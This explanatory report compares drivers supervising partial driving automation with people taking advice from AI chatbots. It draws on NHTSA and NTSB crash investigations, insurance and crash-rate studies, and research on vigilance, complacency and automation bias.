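# Lessons from partial driving automation for users who over-trust AI assistants

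## What partial driving automation and chatbot advice ask of the user

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act at any moment. Carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot, BlueCruise and Super Cruise. It handles most highway driving, so many drivers watch the road less than they should, sometimes with fatal results. Users of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language, seem to be in a similar position, because the answers are usually good but users have to catch the ones that aren't.

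For more than forty years, psychologists have studied people who supervise automated systems in process plants, cockpits and, more recently, cars. Research on people who take advice from chatbots is only a few years old. Supervision means watching or checking an automated system to catch and correct its errors. How far the older findings apply to chatbot users depends on what supervision requires in each setting.

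### Level 2 and its neighbours

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). As Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, the levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, so one car can have features at several levels. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance behind the car in front, is a familiar example. A Level 2 feature handles both at once.

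The car does more at Level 2 than at Level 1, but the driver's duty stays the same. According to SAE's chart, which PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reprints for the public, the person at Levels 0 to 2 is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and must supervise constantly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, goes a little further in *Levels of Automation*, saying that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

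Those last words separate Level 2 from Level 3, where the system does all the driving under certain conditions and prompts the driver when it can no longer continue. The driver may get at least a few seconds to prepare, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation expects that some Level 3 features will let people read, text or watch a video while the system drives. Driverless cars begin at Level 4, where the car needs no human driver within a limited service area, according to *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Level 5 removes that limit. A Level 2 driver may therefore have idle hands and feet, much like a Level 3 driver, but still has as much responsibility as someone in a car with no automation.

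*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on two crashes in 2024, describes the version of Ford's BlueCruise in those cars. BlueCruise keeps the car in the centre of its lane, holds the speed the driver has chosen, slows behind slower traffic and brakes for some obstacles. On certain mapped highways, the driver may let go of the wheel at speeds up to 80 mph. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system gives its first alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. The driver is responsible for everything else, including noticing that the system has failed.

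According to the NTSB, above 65 mph the adaptive cruise control in these cars does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford deliberately designed it this way because the sensors can mistake distant signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. A separate emergency-braking system might still step in, but Ford told investigators it would not expect that at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system and tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it does not mention the 65 mph threshold. Because drivers haven't been told when the cruise control won't brake for a stopped vehicle, they have to watch the road constantly.

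The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calls partial driving automation a convenience feature. It finds no evidence that the technology makes driving safer, and warns that the technology can add risk by letting drivers' attention wander.

### The chatbot as adviser

No standard sorts chatbots into levels. A user asks about a rash, a tenancy deposit, a pension or a quarrel with a sister, and gets back a fluent paragraph or page. This is advice, unlike a drafted email or a picture, because the user may act on it by skipping the doctor, signing the form or moving the money.

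About half of US adults now use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Health is the best-measured kind of advice. In June, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use one to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had used one for health information in the past year. But only 20% said yes when the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about "medical advice". Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since people who look something up may not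 think of it as taking advice.

Fewer people ask AI about money. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. Three-quarters of adults had sought some guidance, so that is about one adult in seven. Surveys less often report how many people acted on what they learned. In Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), 9% of adults had made a saving, budgeting or spending decision based on what they learned from AI, and 5% had made a specific investment.

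The fullest evidence on legal advice is British. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute within two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. One asked for a script to use on the phone after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a former home. In the Quinnipiac poll, 15% of US adults said they had used AI for personal advice. One in ten get emotional support from chatbots, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports twice that rate among adults under 30.

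Few of these people say they have much trust in what they read. In the Quinnipiac poll, 21% of adults thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. Only 3% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

### Trust, reliance and misuse

Low trust and wide use can coexist because trust is a belief and reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and add that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is hardly ever trustworthy can still copy its answers.

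**Over-trust** means believing a system is more capable or reliable than it is. A driver who thinks the car will brake for anything in its path over-trusts it, even if they keep both hands on the wheel.

**Over-reliance** is acting on a system's output when that output is wrong. For example, a chatbot gives a user the wrong deadline for appealing a parking fine, and the user posts the appeal a week late. Researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that users follow. If people in an experiment see 20 wrong answers and follow 12, their over-reliance is 60%, regardless of how many correct answers they followed.

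**Under-reliance** is the reverse error, measured as the share of correct outputs that users reject. For example, a tenant gets correct advice from a chatbot that the landlord owes them their deposit, but drops the matter because "these things make it all up".

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates mean little on their own. A user who follows every answer scores 100% on over-reliance and zero on under-reliance, and a user who ignores every answer scores the opposite. An interface that only makes people suspicious of every answer will lower over-reliance but raise under-reliance.

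**Misuse** has two meanings. In Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 typology, which Ibrahim and colleagues follow, misuse means over-reliance and disuse means under-reliance. Crash investigators use the word more narrowly. The NTSB attributes one of its two crashes partly to "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation, treating the two as separate. The narrower meaning is more useful. It covers use against the maker's instructions, such as answering texts while BlueCruise steers. A driver who does this may know that the system is fallible and just be bored.

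### Bainbridge's ironies and their reuse

Most attempts to apply lessons from older automation to AI go back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable. The designers then leave operators the tasks they could not automate, essentially monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and automation undermines operators' ability to do either.

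Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice, so an operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of monitoring. It also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do so. Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

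Bainbridge's deepest objection is that even an alert operator cannot properly check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than a person. She called this "an impossible task". If human judgement was inadequate for the decision, a human has no clear grounds for overruling the machine.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, builds on her paper to draw four lessons from aviation for generative AI. People monitor badly, struggle to take over when they have been out of the loop, lose their skills, and show automation bias, accepting a machine's output without question or failing to act unless it prompts them. The article's recommendations include keeping users actively engaged, showing new users examples of wrong output, and displaying how confident the system is in an answer. Its evidence on vigilance, takeover and lost skill comes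 from cockpits, control rooms and cars with adaptive cruise control, and it describes applying that evidence to AI systems as extrapolation.

Others have since also applied automation research to AI assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues place chatbots in the line of research that began with Parasuraman and Riley. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) applies reviews of automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military to chatbot advice, and adds that fluent explanations make the advice more credible. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites Bainbridge in predicting that people who over-trust a high-scoring AI will fail to notice what it leaves out. A practitioner's blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who supervise AI agents.

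The analogy between partial driving automation and chatbot advice is appealing but perhaps too simple. People have to do different things when they supervise an autopilot, respond to a hospital alert or read a chatbot's advice, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

### The two tasks side by side

| | Level 2 driver | Person taking a chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Form of checking | Watching the road without a break | Judging one finished answer at a time |
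| Time to act | Seconds | Usually hours or days |
| Visibility of the error | The hazard is in plain view | A wrong answer reads like a right one |
| Ability to do the task unaided | Nearly always | Often lacking |
| When mistakes come to light | Almost at once | Weeks or years later, or never |

A Level 2 driver on an empty highway does much what Mackworth's subjects did, looking for a rare event in a scene where little happens. A chatbot's answer arrives complete, and the user has to pay attention only while reading it, so the half-hour limit hardly applies. But Bainbridge also claimed that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. This lapse, which later researchers classed as complacency, does not depend on long watches. Someone who has had two hundred good answers in a row is in the same position when reading the next one, however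 short it is.

Chatbot users usually have far more time to check than drivers do. At 70 mph a car covers about 100 feet a second, so it travels more than 500 feet in the five seconds that BlueCruise allows before its first alert. Someone with a question about a pension can take a week to check the answer, and Bainbridge thought that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the most common reason Kikuchi and colleagues recorded for asking a chatbot about health was to get information quickly, at 28% of adults, and someone who wants a quick answer is unlikely to spend an hour checking it. A few users, such as someone with chest pain, have no time to check.

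Failures are easier for the driver to see, though. A driver who looks up can see a stopped car ahead, but not whether the system has registered it, and the first sign of failure may be that the driver's own car does not slow. Bainbridge's rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Level 2 systems meet it in part and chatbots hardly at all, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, chatbots present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a brief containing six court cases that did not exist. Nothing in the text showed that the cases were invented, so finding the error meant checking another source.

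The phrase "impossible task" fits many chatbot users better than it fits drivers, who are good at spotting a stopped car when they look. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 20% of adults use chatbots to help understand lab results, and one person in the JUSTICE study pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Users like these cannot test the answer against what they already know, but they may still be able to check it, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the output was easy compared with solving the problem alone, and could increase it otherwise. Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE sample consulted a chatbot alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources. These were sources consulted about the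 dispute, and the figures do not show that anyone used them to check what the chatbot had told them.

The two tasks differ most in the feedback users get. If a Level 2 system drifts towards the lane line, an attentive driver notices within a second or two, corrects it, and learns something about the system. A person who follows a poor investment tip may not find out for ten years, or ever, because nobody can show them how the alternative would have turned out. Users who do not hear about wrong answers will tend to count them as right and so overestimate the chatbot's reliability. Drivers can be misled in the same way. A driver who glances at a phone on a clear road and comes to no harm has some reason to think that doing so is safe.

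These differences suggest a tentative hypothesis. Mechanisms that work through experience of a usually correct system should affect both drivers and chatbot users, while those that require constant watching or a reaction within seconds should affect only drivers. Chatbot users should also face a problem that drivers mostly avoid, which is that they may read a wrong answer carefully and still not notice that it is wrong. If so, people with ample time will still follow a large share of wrong answers, and making answers easier to check will help them more than reminders to pay attention. The hypothesis fails if unhurried users catch most errors unaided, or if a long run of good answers does not change how they check.

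## What crash investigations found about drivers who stopped supervising

The largest body of evidence on drivers who stopped supervising comes from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Autopilot combines a cruise control that follows the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA first looked into crashes involving emergency responders, then widened the investigation in June 2022 (file number EA22002). When NHTSA closed it in April 2024, the investigation covered about two million cars.

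### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at impact or shortly before. Investigators examined 446 of them in detail, from January 2018 to August 2022, using onboard video, data logs and event data recorders, which store data from the last seconds before a crash. The other 510, from the following year, came from reports that carmakers must file with the agency. For these, investigators relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. Of the 956 crashes, they kept 467 and set aside 489.

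| What investigators concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | | |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver overrode the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | | |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
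| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

NHTSA set aside 16 of the 29 fatal crashes it reviewed. In seven of those 16, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. A claim that Autopilot was on is therefore weak evidence until someone has read the logs, and death counts based on such claims may be too high. They may also miss crashes that nobody linked to Autopilot.

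Among the crashes NHTSA kept in its analysis, all the deaths occurred in the 211 frontal collisions. In the slippery-road crashes, cars lost traction and left the lane almost immediately, in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations. In the steering-override crashes, drivers seem to have switched off Autosteer without noticing while the cruise control stayed on, a case of mode confusion.

### What drivers did before the frontal crashes

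The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA reports 49 injuries for the 211 crashes, but its table lists the same number for just the 143 crashes in the detailed batch, so the full count is probably higher.

Investigators estimated how long an attentive driver would have had to react, counting from when the hazard would have come into view until impact. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed batch. The hazard was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 of the 109 (17%) and for between five and ten seconds in another 40 (37%), so in more than half, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds. The driver would have had two to five seconds in 42 crashes and less than two in only eight.

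At 70 mph, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 400 feet to stop. NHTSA argues that even in the eight fastest crashes, an attentive driver could have braked enough to make the impact less severe.

In the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than one second before the crash, and 78% either never steered or steered only in the last second. In one of the crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across the road. In another, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it, and the bus and child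 in time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

These drivers did not need any special knowledge to catch the system's error. They only had to look up.

NHTSA found that drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", so the cars' monitoring system had counted drivers as attentive when they were not watching the road. Investigators saw the same late or missing reactions across every generation of Tesla's hardware. They also tested rival Level 2 systems and concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023.

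NHTSA did not compare these drivers with people who crashed while steering for themselves, some of whom are also looking at a phone when they fail to brake. The figures are therefore good evidence that the drivers were not supervising, but weaker evidence of how much of that inattention Autopilot caused.

NHTSA's explanation also goes further than its crash data. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, the agency blames a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is a claim about over-trust, but braking and steering logs don't record what drivers believed. Someone would have to ask the drivers, which is impossible in the worst crashes because they died.

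### Four earlier Tesla crashes

The NTSB, which investigated the BlueCruise crashes, studies far fewer cases than NHTSA but in much more depth. It names a probable cause, which can combine several people's failures, and sometimes adds contributing factors. It does not assign blame or legal liability.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the first fatal crash of this kind that it investigated. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across the highway. The car was traveling at 74 mph and passed under the trailer, killing the car's driver. According to KQED, investigators found that he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that Autopilot was in use. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield,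 combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing him to stay disengaged from driving for so long.

The Culver City crash of January 2018 hurt nobody, so investigators could interview the driver. He was commuting to Los Angeles in a Model S with coffee and a bagel. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reconstructs the last few seconds. The Tesla was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle moved right to avoid a fire truck parked across the lane. The Tesla did not recognise the fire truck and sped up towards the 80 mph the driver had set. It sounded a collision warning half a second before it hit the truck at 31 mph, and the driver neither braked nor steered. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car had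 detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. He may have touched the wheel for longer, since the sensor measured turning force and he said he was resting his hand lightly on the wheel.

The Tesla driver who crashed into a fire truck told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself. He also called the technology reliable, and he had owned the car for about six months. NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck* gives the probable cause as his failure to respond because of inattention and overreliance, together with a design that let him disengage from driving and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance. Understanding that the car did not fully drive itself did not keep him watching the road. He may still have trusted it too much in this situation, expecting it to handle whatever appeared when the vehicle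 ahead changed lanes.

Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the paved area between a highway and an exit ramp. It struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. This is the only one of the four crashes in which Autopilot steered the car into danger. In the others, it failed to react to something in front of the car. The NTSB concluded that the driver did not correct the steering because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and was relying too much on Autopilot. It also concluded that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash by making it easy for him to be complacent.

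In March 2019 a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, drove under a semitrailer at 69 mph. The car in Williston had also driven under a semitrailer nearly three years earlier, and in both crashes the truck had failed to yield and the car's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* repeats the finding of inattention due to overreliance, but it assigns responsibility more widely, faulting Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA for not developing a way to verify that carmakers built in safeguards to enforce such limits.

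Each of the four probable causes includes both the driver's overreliance on automation and a system that allowed it. In the three fatal cases, investigators inferred overreliance from phone records, steering data and the driver's lack of reaction. The inference is reasonable, but it cannot distinguish a driver who trusted the car completely from one who was taking a chance. After the Mountain View investigation, the board said that unless Tesla improved its monitoring, it expected more misuse "and the risk for future crashes will remain", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. The Warrenton crash came three years later, and the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 involved another manufacturer's system.

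### The crash in Katy, Texas

A more recent case shows why first reports should be read with care. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office he had been using Tesla's automated driving feature, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). NHTSA opened a special crash investigation three days later. Over the past decade, it had opened 46 such investigations into Teslas using driver-assistance or self-driving technology.

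The driver of a Tesla that hit a Texas house told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July that draws on the car's data, confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but reports that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it hit the house. The Next Web also reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Police had already arrested him on a manslaughter charge by early July, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

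Fortune (2026) took the NTSB's findings to suggest that the software was not to blame. The Next Web went further and reported that the NTSB had found that the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB's preliminary report does not determine a probable cause or explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. Still, on present evidence, the Katy crash should not be grouped with those in Williston and Mountain View, because the Katy driver took over the car's speed by flooring the accelerator, while the drivers in the other crashes did nothing.

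### Why crash counts are not crash rates

The Katy crash would still count as a Level 2 crash in federal statistics. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Carmakers must report these crashes whether or not the system or the driver's inattention contributed to the outcome.

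Most reports in the resulting database come from Tesla, which had filed 2,439 by December 2025, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. One other maker had filed 99 and another 60, eight had filed between 10 and 31, and nine had filed fewer than 10. Yet the technology is also common in other makers' cars. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, 54% had lane centering, and all of those also had adaptive cruise control.

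Much of the gap comes from how companies find out about crashes. Many Teslas send crash data to the company over a cellular link, a technology called telematics, and 83% of Tesla's reports began that way. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, so Ford usually had to learn of a crash from someone else. It learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford filed 35 reports in four and a half years, only two of which listed telematics as the source. The NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify their makers of crashes automatically.

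Automatic reporting probably does not explain the whole gap. Without the Tesla reports that began with telematics, about 400 remain, still four times the next company's total. Tesla owners might use their system more, or the system might crash more often per mile. Nobody can tell which from the database, because it does not record how many miles people drive with each system on. The NTSB listed this kind of exposure data among the safety issues in its 2017 Williston report.

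Tesla's own count is incomplete too. Its cars need a cellular connection and a working antenna after the impact to send crash data, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that this system had never reported to Tesla. Tesla mostly receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag or another device with an explosive charge, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into why Tesla had apparently not been reporting crashes promptly.

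### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

These findings don't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall, because investigators see the crashes that happened when supervision failed, but not those a car avoided by keeping its distance while the driver was daydreaming. Tesla says the overall effect is favourable, and the crash rates it publishes show its cars travelling further between crashes with Autopilot than without it.

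NHTSA objects that Tesla usually bases these rates only on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, which leaves out most crashes that police record. This is a serious problem when comparing Tesla's rate with a national rate based on police reports. It matters less when comparing Teslas with each other, because the same kinds of crash are left out of both rates, unless Autopilot changes how severe crashes are.

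The mix of roads is a bigger problem for that comparison. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the US in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. A mile of interstate driving therefore produced about a third as many crashes as a mile elsewhere. If people used a system only on interstates, its crash rate would be about a third of the rate on all other roads even if the system had no effect on safety. Cicchino cites work by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

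Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on carmakers' own figures. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from companies that insure 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US, and can compare cars of the same model with and without a given feature. In an early bulletin, HLDI concluded that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but asked for more research into how. Later results were less encouraging. IIHS (2024) reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and that adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction.

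BMWs showed a similar pattern. Warning and emergency braking were associated with a 13% reduction in the same kind of claim, or 25% in cars that also had adaptive cruise control. The partial automation package added no statistically significant reduction beyond that. Even the extra benefit from adaptive cruise control is doubtful, because Cicchino later found that those cars also had a more capable emergency-braking system.

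Claims data do not include the type of road, though, and most claims come from minor, low-speed collisions, which could obscure a real benefit on highways. Cicchino therefore used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which these systems might prevent, and calculated rates per mile on limited-access highways.

In the initial results, Rogues with warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist. Lane-departure crash rates were 44% lower for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, while lane-departure prevention without it had no significant effect.

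Then Cicchino ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers rarely use ProPILOT Assist there, and below 37 mph its lane centering works only when the car is following another. Most of the benefit should have disappeared on these roads if the system were preventing the crashes, but it did not, which suggests that something else about the cars or their owners was responsible. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, because the differences were largest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them. But better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can hardly account for the whole difference. Buyers of the more expensive version may also drive differently. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on either kind of road.

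Features that act only in an emergency have a much better record. HLDI's study of 2015–23 Mazdas, described in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, compared bundles ranging from emergency braking alone to a package with lane-departure prevention and a driver-attention alert. The bundles were associated with reductions in claims of up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). With most of these features, the driver is still driving and so is less tempted to stop watching. Cars with partial automation usually have these features too, so a Level 2 car can be safer than an older car even if its Level 2 system doesn't improve safety.

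The evidence on partial automation itself is still thin. The Nissan and BMW systems are several years old and require hands on the wheel, and newer ones may do better. Cicchino cites one study of GM's hands-free Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between cars with and without it, and another that found drivers braked hard less often while it was on. Her own study and HLDI's are also limited because they compare cars that have a system with cars that do not, without knowing whether it was on at the time of a crash. Most owners switch these systems on only occasionally, so the comparisons could miss even a substantial benefit or harm during use.

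## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Crash logs show that drivers were not watching the road, but not why. Psychologists offer two explanations, which are easy to confuse. The **vigilance decrement** means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. A driver affected by it is trying to watch and misses things anyway, so a rest break should help. **Complacency** means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A rest break should do little for a complacent driver, who has turned to something else.

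### Watching for too long

Norman Mackworth began his clock experiments during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators hunting submarines could watch a screen before they started missing contacts. Each volunteer sat alone for two hours, watching a single pointer move one step a second around a blank clock face. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 74% in the second, and slightly fewer after that. When Mackworth told them after each jump whether they had caught it, the decline almost disappeared.

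Grier et al. (2003) describe evidence that watching for rare signals is hard and often stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. This differs from the more obvious explanation, that watching a clock is dull and makes people drowsy. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary that draws on psychology and neuroscience, goes further than Grier et al. and calls perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible.

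Some of this decline in attention surely happens in cars. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes and the Culver City driver for 29, about when Mackworth's volunteers began to miss more signals. But a fire truck parked across a lane stays in view for several seconds, so a tired driver has more chances to notice it than the volunteers had to notice a brief double jump of the pointer. Even after two hours, the volunteers still caught more than 70% of the signals. The Williston driver hardly touched the wheel, and seems more likely to have stopped supervising than to have been struggling to stay attentive.

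### Complacency in a flight simulator

Aviation investigators used the word "complacency" long before anyone had measured it. NASA's incident-reporting system included it as a category, meaning roughly a self-satisfied and unjustified assumption that all is well. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, which they described as the first evidence of how complacency affects performance. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already detailed the design of what appears to be the first experiment, which involved 24 adults.

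Participants in a simple flight simulation used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, moved fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at a set level, and looked after four gauges. They did the first two tasks by hand, while software corrected most gauge faults automatically. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. Each person completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with sixteen faults in each block.

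For one set of participants, the software caught the same share of faults in every block. That share was 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of them and 9 of the 16 (56%) for the other half. For everyone else, the software alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected unchanging software to make people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form their view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

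The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of its misses. Those whose software had constant reliability caught about a third on average. The researchers then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes without warning. The constant-reliability group improved but never reached the level of the other group.

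In the second experiment, by contrast, the gauges were the only job, and people detected the software's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant. This is the clearest reason to treat complacency and the vigilance decrement as separate problems. Mackworth's volunteers got worse even with nothing else to do, whereas these participants watched well until other work competed for their attention.

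In the 1992 study, participants neglected software that missed nearly half the faults about as much as software that missed one in eight. This complicates the idea that people stop checking because a system is usually right. They seem to have stopped checking because the software's performance never changed. The researchers thought complacency would also cause trouble at 99% reliability or higher, but they did not test this. Both reliability levels they tested are well below what drivers get from a Level 2 car on an ordinary highway.

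A chatbot's reliability varies with the topic. It may be excellent on cooking times and poor on local parking rules. This variation should keep users alert, but only if they notice the bad answers. In the simulation, when a person caught a fault, the pointer returned to the centre at once. A fault that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds, so people could easily miss it without knowing. Chatbot users usually don't find out when they miss a bad answer either.

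### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research alongside experiments on decision aids, which recommend an action instead of carrying it out. Researchers had usually explained automation bias, the habit of accepting an aid's output or waiting for its prompt, as a mental shortcut. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it overlaps with complacency, and that both depend on where people direct their attention.

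Complacency occurs when a person has several tasks and not enough attention for all of them. The manual tasks get worse immediately when neglected, so the person keeps returning to them. The automated task has been going well and seems to need no attention, so the person gradually stops watching it and isn't looking when the automation fails. Nearly every skipped check turns out to have been harmless, which makes the next one easier to skip.

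A decision aid's recommendation can change what a person attends to, because someone who already has an answer has less reason to look for other evidence. Some people look at evidence that contradicts the aid and still fail to take it in, so their eye movements would look like checking even though they hadn't really checked. Looking without taking in the evidence is the closer parallel to chatbot advice, where the user may read an answer and a source in full without comparing them.

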